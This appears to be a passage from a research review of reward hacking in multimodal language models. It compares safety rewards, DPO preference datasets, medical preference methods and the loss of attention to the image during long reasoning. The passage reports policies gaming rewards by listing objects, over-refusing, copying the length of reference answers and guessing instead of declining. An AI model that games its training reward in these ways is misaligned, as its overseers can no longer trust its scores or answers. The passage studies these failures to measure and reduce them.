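Yao and colleagues also define a newly rewarded failure rate, which is the share of answers the judge classifies as hacking among the policy's answers that get a higher training reward than the fine-tuned model's answer to the same question. Suppose the policy hacks on 40 of 100 questions. If its reward rose on 50 questions and 30 of those answers are hacks, the newly rewarded failure rate is 60%, compared with an overall hacking rate of 40%, so the gains in reward are concentrated on bad answers.

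The newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the hacking rate at both 2B and 32B, with both the outcome-only and the reference-answer reward. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The measure alone cannot show this, because it does not account for whether the fine-tuned model had already failed on the same question, so some newly rewarded failures may have existed before reinforcement learning.

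Directly comparing the answers from before and after reinforcement learning gives better evidence. The judge scored both from 0 to 10. With the outcome-only reward, the average score fell by 0.98 for the 2B model and by 0.64 for the 32B model, where 54.9% of the answers got worse. With reference answers, the average rose at every model size, though only by 0.01 at 8B, and between 26% and 42% of the answers still got worse.

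### What each addition changed

These are the hacking rates on clean data, meaning requests that are clearly harmless or clearly risky:

| Model size | Outcome only | With reference answers | With keyword-checked evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Adding reference answers lowered the rate at every size, by about 55 of the 320 answers at 2B and about 20 at 32B. Part of the improvement may come from lowering the weight on refusals at the same time. The judge also compares answers with the same kind of reference that the reward uses, so a policy trained to repeat the reference's words has an advantage in the test.

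Larger models hacked the reward less, but size did not make up for a bad reward. The 32B model with the outcome-only reward did worse than the 4B model with reference answers.

Adding the keyword-checked evidence raised the rate at all four model sizes by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, or only seven to eleven answers out of 320. Any one of these differences could easily be due to chance. Seeing an increase at every size makes a real effect more likely, although the four models shared their training prompts and test questions.

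In another version of the experiment, Yao and colleagues added ambiguous requests to both the training and the test data. At 2B, the hacking rates rose to 48.1%, 30.6% and 36.7%. For the outcome-only reward, the increase follows almost directly from the scoring, which gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, even though the reference answers respond to such requests and add a safety note. The second reward favours answering them, but its hacking rate also rose, by 3 to 5 percentage points at each size. Ambiguous requests therefore seem to increase hacking even when the reward does not directly encourage refusal.

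### Does the verifier's reliability decide the outcome?

Yao and colleagues argue that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable. They attribute the higher hacking rates to the fact that a policy can satisfy a keyword check by naming objects without using the image. To test this, they trained a model on questions about charts and had Qwen3-VL-235B judge whether the image supported each answer's claims. Adding this judgement to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

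The Opera House example shows the weakness of the keyword check. Suppose the reference is "The Sydney Opera House, designed by Jørn Utzon, with a ferry in front." The table shows how two parts of the reward would treat four answers, assuming that neither fireworks nor seagulls are on the evidence list.

| Answer | Points for coverage | Penalty for unlisted words |
|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 3.00 | 0 |
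| Adds "and fireworks overhead" (false) | 3.00 | 0.32 |
| Adds "and seagulls overhead" (true) | 3.00 | 0.32 |
| Names Frank Lloyd Wright instead of Jørn Utzon (false) | 2.76 | 0.53 |

Mentioning the nonexistent fireworks does not lower the coverage score, because no word of the reference is missing. The penalty reduces the reward for mentioning them, but also reduces it just as much for mentioning real seagulls. The keyword reward may therefore have done harm by discouraging specific, true statements as well as by encouraging lists of objects. The experiment added the bonus and the penalty together, so it cannot show which of them raised the hacking rate.

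The chart result is also inconclusive, because the task changed along with the verifier. Chart questions have short, definite answers and give the policy little reason to refuse, and the hacking rate was already low. The judge might have worked less well on the safety task. It adds 1 point for an answer that the image fully supports, subtracts 1 for an answer that the image does not fully support, and gives 0 for a refusal. A policy that was unsure what the image showed could avoid the penalty by refusing, and refusal is the fault that the safety test mostly measures.

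On charts, the same model was the verifier during training and the judge afterwards. (According to an appendix, the judge was never used in training, which contradicts the description of the chart reward.) Training on a judge's verdicts should raise the scores that judge gives, even if the answers become no more accurate. An experiment to isolate the verifier's effect would use both kinds of verifier on both tasks and have people or an unrelated model grade the answers.

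The general idea is plausible. The RoVRM experiments support it better than those by Yao and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues changed only the data used to train the reward model. Yao and colleagues showed only that one crude keyword check probably did slight harm on one task.

### How fast an algorithm learns a bad reward

In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues used an absurd reward to compare algorithms. The policy earned 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and lost 1 point for almost any other answer, whatever the request. They separately trained models with 2B, 4B and 8B parameters using GRPO, DAPO and RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group.

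GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53%, and RLOO's was 67% or 68%. DAPO's fell from 67.2% with the 2B model to 45.5% with the 8B model. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward is uncertain, and say it resists hacking because of how it normalises rewards. If one of eight answers contains the special sentence and the others score −1, that answer has an advantage of 6 under RLOO but only 2.6 under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

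However, GRPO was also the slowest of the three to raise its reward, and it may be just as slow when the reward is well designed. The test compared the algorithms after similar amounts of training, so it doesn't show whether GRPO would hack the reward less than RLOO at the same reward level.

### Preference data on a shared base model

None of these rewards came from human preferences. Yao and colleagues expect the same mismatch wherever a reward is imperfect, but they did not test a learned reward. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from Apple, did test one. It applied different preference datasets and training methods to the same model, LLaVA-1.6-7B. The model is now old, but such comparisons on a single base model are still uncommon.

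They first trained it with DPO on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, using a later version of RLHF-V with about 5,700 pairs. Then they cut each dataset to 5,000 pairs, so dataset size could not explain the differences. They gave the judge the image for MMHal-Bench.

| Training data | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage | MMVet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% | 43.9 |
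| VLFeedback, 80,000 | 81.8 | 2.99 | 90.6 | 66.7% | 43.9 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% | 43.2 |
| POVID, 17,000 | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.1 | 73.5% | 40.6 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% | 43.4 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3% | 37.2 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% | 39.7 |

No dataset was best on every measure. At equal size, training on the RLHF-V corrections gave the highest MMHal-Bench score but made the model less helpful on LLaVA-Bench and led it to name fewer objects. POVID improved POPE and coverage but raised MMHal-Bench less. Dataset size also mattered, since the full VLFeedback raised LLaVA-Bench by almost ten points and lowered POPE by almost five, while the small sample barely changed either. Removing about an eighth of the RLHF-V pairs changed the MMVet score by 2.6 points, so small differences in the table deserve little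 weight.

Amirloo and colleagues then kept VLFeedback's questions and preferred answers but replaced each rejected answer with a version of the preferred one in which GPT-4 had inserted mistakes. Scores rose from 3.00 to 3.33 on MMHal-Bench and from 83.1 to 86.7 on LLaVA-Bench, but fell from 43.2 to 38.0 on MMVet. A rejected answer that differs from the preferred one in only a few claims seems to give a clearer signal about hallucination than one that was just ranked lower.

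The source of the preferred answers mattered less. The model scored 3.02 on MMHal-Bench and 86.8 on LLaVA-Bench when all of them came from GPT-4V, and 3.01 and 88.6 when they came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained.

#### A learned reward that recognises edited text

The same study shows that a learned reward can do worse than guessing outside its training data. A reward model trained on POVID ranked 99% of unseen POVID pairs correctly but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs, where guessing would get 50%. One trained on RLHF-V ranked 86% of RLHF-V pairs correctly but only 12% of POVID pairs.

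Scores so far below chance suggest that the reward models had learned to recognise edited text. In POVID, the original answer is preferred over the edited one, while in RLHF-V the edited answer is preferred. A reward model that detects editing would do very well on one dataset and very badly on the other. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that reward models can rank such pairs almost as well without the image.

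Reinforcement learning with the POVID reward model was unstable, and the policy's answers collapsed. Training was stable with a reward model trained on VLFeedback, which is larger and ranks answers from different models instead of editing them. The resulting PPO policy scored 3.09 on MMHal-Bench, about the same as DPO on POVID at 3.07, but its coverage was lower (67.2% against 73.5%). The two policies differ in preference data as well as algorithm.

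Amirloo and colleagues also noticed that policies with a higher training reward did not do better on the benchmarks. Policies with a stronger KL penalty stayed closer to the reference model and earned less reward, but had better benchmark results. Yao and colleagues predict this pattern for learned rewards, though Amirloo and colleagues mention it only in a footnote and give no figures.

#### New answers during training

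In an online version of DPO, the policy generates new answers during training and a larger model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, picks the better one. On RLHF-V's prompts, online DPO avoided most of the damage to helpfulness. It scored 79.7 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 70.6 for ordinary DPO, and the MMHal-Bench scores were almost equal, at 3.27 and 3.26. On POVID's prompts, online DPO was again better on LLaVA-Bench but worse on POPE and MMHal-Bench. Amirloo and colleagues point out that POVID's pairs target hallucination directly, whereas two answers by the same policy may not differ in hallucination.

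### Medical models and the words that matter

One word, such as "left", can decide whether a radiology report is correct. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether DPO training affects such words. They gave the same reports to models trained with DPO, MMedPO (which gives more weight to clinically important pairs) and their own method, FIRE-MPO. For each report, they recorded which model had most increased the probability of the medical words relative to the reference model. The DPO model had the largest increase on 14% of correct reports, the MMedPO model on 27% and the FIRE-MPO model on 59%.

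This is a ranking of three models, so it doesn't show what share of DPO's reward falls on medical words. It is also unclear whether the emphasis on medical words depends on their being right. FIRE-MPO came first on 58% of the incorrect reports as well. According to the table's caption, this means it gave the highest reward, in which case the model favours medical words whether they are true or false. According to the text, it means the model penalised the errors most strongly, which would be the desired result.

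The study also found a form of reward hacking in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. Developers often use an expert's reference answer as the preferred answer and the model's own output as the rejected one. The two differ in length and structure as well as accuracy. After training on such pairs, the model ranked more of them correctly and copied the length of the references, but its medical accuracy did not improve. FIRE-MPO instead starts from the model's own answer and changes only the incorrect medical words, or inserts an error if the answer was right. The two answers then have the same style, as in RLHF-V.

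FIRE-MPO rewards only the words that differ between the two answers. To stop the model from giving the right answer without evidence, it also adds a copy of the image with noise over the relevant lesion or body part, and reverses the preference for that copy. However, this trains the model to favor the wrong answer when the evidence is missing, rather than to respond that the image is inconclusive.

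Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues ran six preference methods under one protocol on a medical model and a general-purpose model. The averages below are simple means of their seven scores for medical questions and X-ray reports. They differ somewhat from the paper's averages, which do not match its individual scores.

| Method | Rewards only the changed words | Uses a damaged image | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
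|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | | 61.9 | 66.6 |
| DPO | No | No | 64.4 | 66.4 |
| mDPO | No | Yes | 63.7 | 66.8 |
| MMedPO | No | Yes | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| RRPO | Yes | No | 67.6 | 68.1 |
| Mask-DPO | Yes | No | 61.2 | 68.6 |
| FIRE-MPO | Yes | Yes | 69.4 | 70.5 |

FIRE-MPO had the best average for both models. Rewarding only the changed words helped in three of the four tests that didn't use a damaged image. But Mask-DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on the medical model, mainly because of poorer X-ray reports. Adding the damaged image alone made little difference, as mDPO scored within a point of DPO on both models.

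Removing the KL penalty from FIRE-MPO had the largest effect of any change in the ablation, lowering the score for X-ray reports by 22 points. When a reward depends on only a few words, only the penalty constrains the rest. FIRE-MPO measures drift from the reference model in both directions, which discourages the policy both from losing responses the reference model could produce and from producing responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability.

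### Longer reasoning and attention to the image

Rewards for correct answers usually train a model to reason at length before it answers, and this can weaken its use of the image. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. All eight did worse on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. Models trained only with reinforcement learning declined less than those that first learned to imitate written reasoning.

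The eight models differ in training data and procedure as well as reward, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of the training data is observational because they did not retrain any models. Their second experiment is more informative because it varied the length of reasoning within the same model by shifting its internal states. As reasoning grew longer, accuracy typically rose and then fell. Perception questions needed less reasoning than mathematics problems, but the models also did worse on perception when the reasoning was left empty.

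In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy on MMStar, a test of visual understanding, and on HallusionBench fell by more than two points from its peak to the end of the reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5 classify the errors of one model, Vision-R1, and it attributed 55% to perception, 33% to logic and the rest to knowledge.

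Many of the perception errors disappeared if the model stopped earlier, but this overstates the harm of continuing. An error counted as recoverable if the model was right at any of several earlier points, and a model that changes its answer to a yes/no question will often be right at one of those points by luck. Tian and colleagues call the measure loose. The drop of about two points in accuracy is a better estimate of the net harm.

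Attention to the image also declined as the reasoning grew longer. Reinserting the image at four places raised accuracy by about 1.5 points, which suggests that the decline causes some of the errors. The gain is too small to support the paper's claim that the decline is the fundamental cause.

#### A reward for continuing to see

Their method, VAPO, adds a perception term to the reward. GPT-5 writes true and false claims about each training image, in equal numbers. During training, the policy must judge such claims at 20 random points in its reasoning, and the reward is

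R = R_accuracy + R_format + 0.1 · R_perception, with the last term only if the answer is correct

R_perception is a weighted share of correct judgements, with a claim at the end counting about 4.5 times as much as one at the beginning. The term applies only to correct answers, which stops the policy from earning it with trivially short reasoning.

When every answer in a GRPO group is correct and has the right format, only the perception term varies. GRPO then divides by that term's standard deviation, so perception alone determines the advantages, even though its weight is only 0.1.

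VAPO's controlled comparison varies the number of claims the policy is asked to judge. With no claims, the method is ordinary GRPO, and average accuracy over ten benchmarks rose as the number increased to 20. VAPO's 7B model also beat the best earlier reasoning model by an average of 2.0 points in mathematics and 3.2 on general benchmarks, but the earlier models were trained differently. The perception term tests whether the policy can judge claims from another source, but does not check the claims in the policy's own reasoning.

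#### What the decline in attention means

Later work has found the decline in other models, but interpretations differ. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found on four benchmarks that attention to the image rose and then faded as the answer grew longer. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that hallucinations were markedly more common among the 30% of tokens with the least attention to the image. That is a correlation, and tokens late in an answer may be less reliable for other reasons.

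Some decline in attention to the image is inevitable. *Don't Blink* (2026) explains that image and text tokens compete for attention, and the number of image tokens stays fixed while the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the image would get 91%. After 1,000 text tokens it would get 50%, although nothing had gone wrong. The paper adds that the harm depends on whether the task requires the model to keep looking at the image. A model that has read two numbers from a chart can add them without the chart, but one tracing a route on a map needs to look again.

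Total attention to the image may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) examined failures on questions about text in images and found that models often described the scene correctly but focused on irrelevant parts of it. Rewarding more attention to the image would not correct this.

According to *ReGround* (2026), whether looking at the image again improves a model's answer depends largely on how well the model diagnoses what went wrong. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) tested reasoning models on problems that lacked essential visual information. The models reconsidered more often, both in words and by referring to the image, but rarely declined to answer. Rewarding only correct answers may encourage guessing, because a guess can earn the reward but declining to answer cannot.

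### Do gains in grounding make other facts more accurate?

None of these comparisons measures visual grounding and world accuracy separately. Improving one would not obviously improve the other, since checking an answer against an image of the Opera House can't confirm who designed it.

The nearest evidence comes from the MMVet scores reported by Amirloo and colleagues, since MMVet tests knowledge together with visual reasoning. All six runs on the public datasets improved MMHal-Bench scores but lowered MMVet scores, by between 0.1 and 6.8 points. The researchers suspect that the preference data lacked the specialised knowledge that MMVet requires. However, when they combined 5,000 POVID pairs with rejected answers that the policy wrote while most of the image was hidden, MMVet rose from 43.9 to 45.5 and POPE from 86.4 to 88.4, with little change on MMHal-Bench.

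MMVet combines several abilities into one score, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that a model makes more false statements about the world. The largest drops came from RLHF-V, which also made the model name fewer objects. Those drops may therefore reflect less complete answers, with no loss of knowledge.

VAPO's results are just as hard to interpret. Its 7B model scored 60.2 on MMMU, which tests knowledge and perception together, compared with 52.7 for the original Qwen2.5-VL. Earlier reasoning models without the perception term had already reached 59.1, so most of the gain probably comes from training on reasoning. The medical scores also combine knowledge and perception, because a correct finding requires both seeing the abnormality and knowing its name.

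The error analysis by Tian and colleagues comes closest to a usable test because it counts perception errors and knowledge errors separately. Applying it to two policies that differ only in the grounding term would show whether knowledge errors fall along with perception errors, stay the same or become more common.
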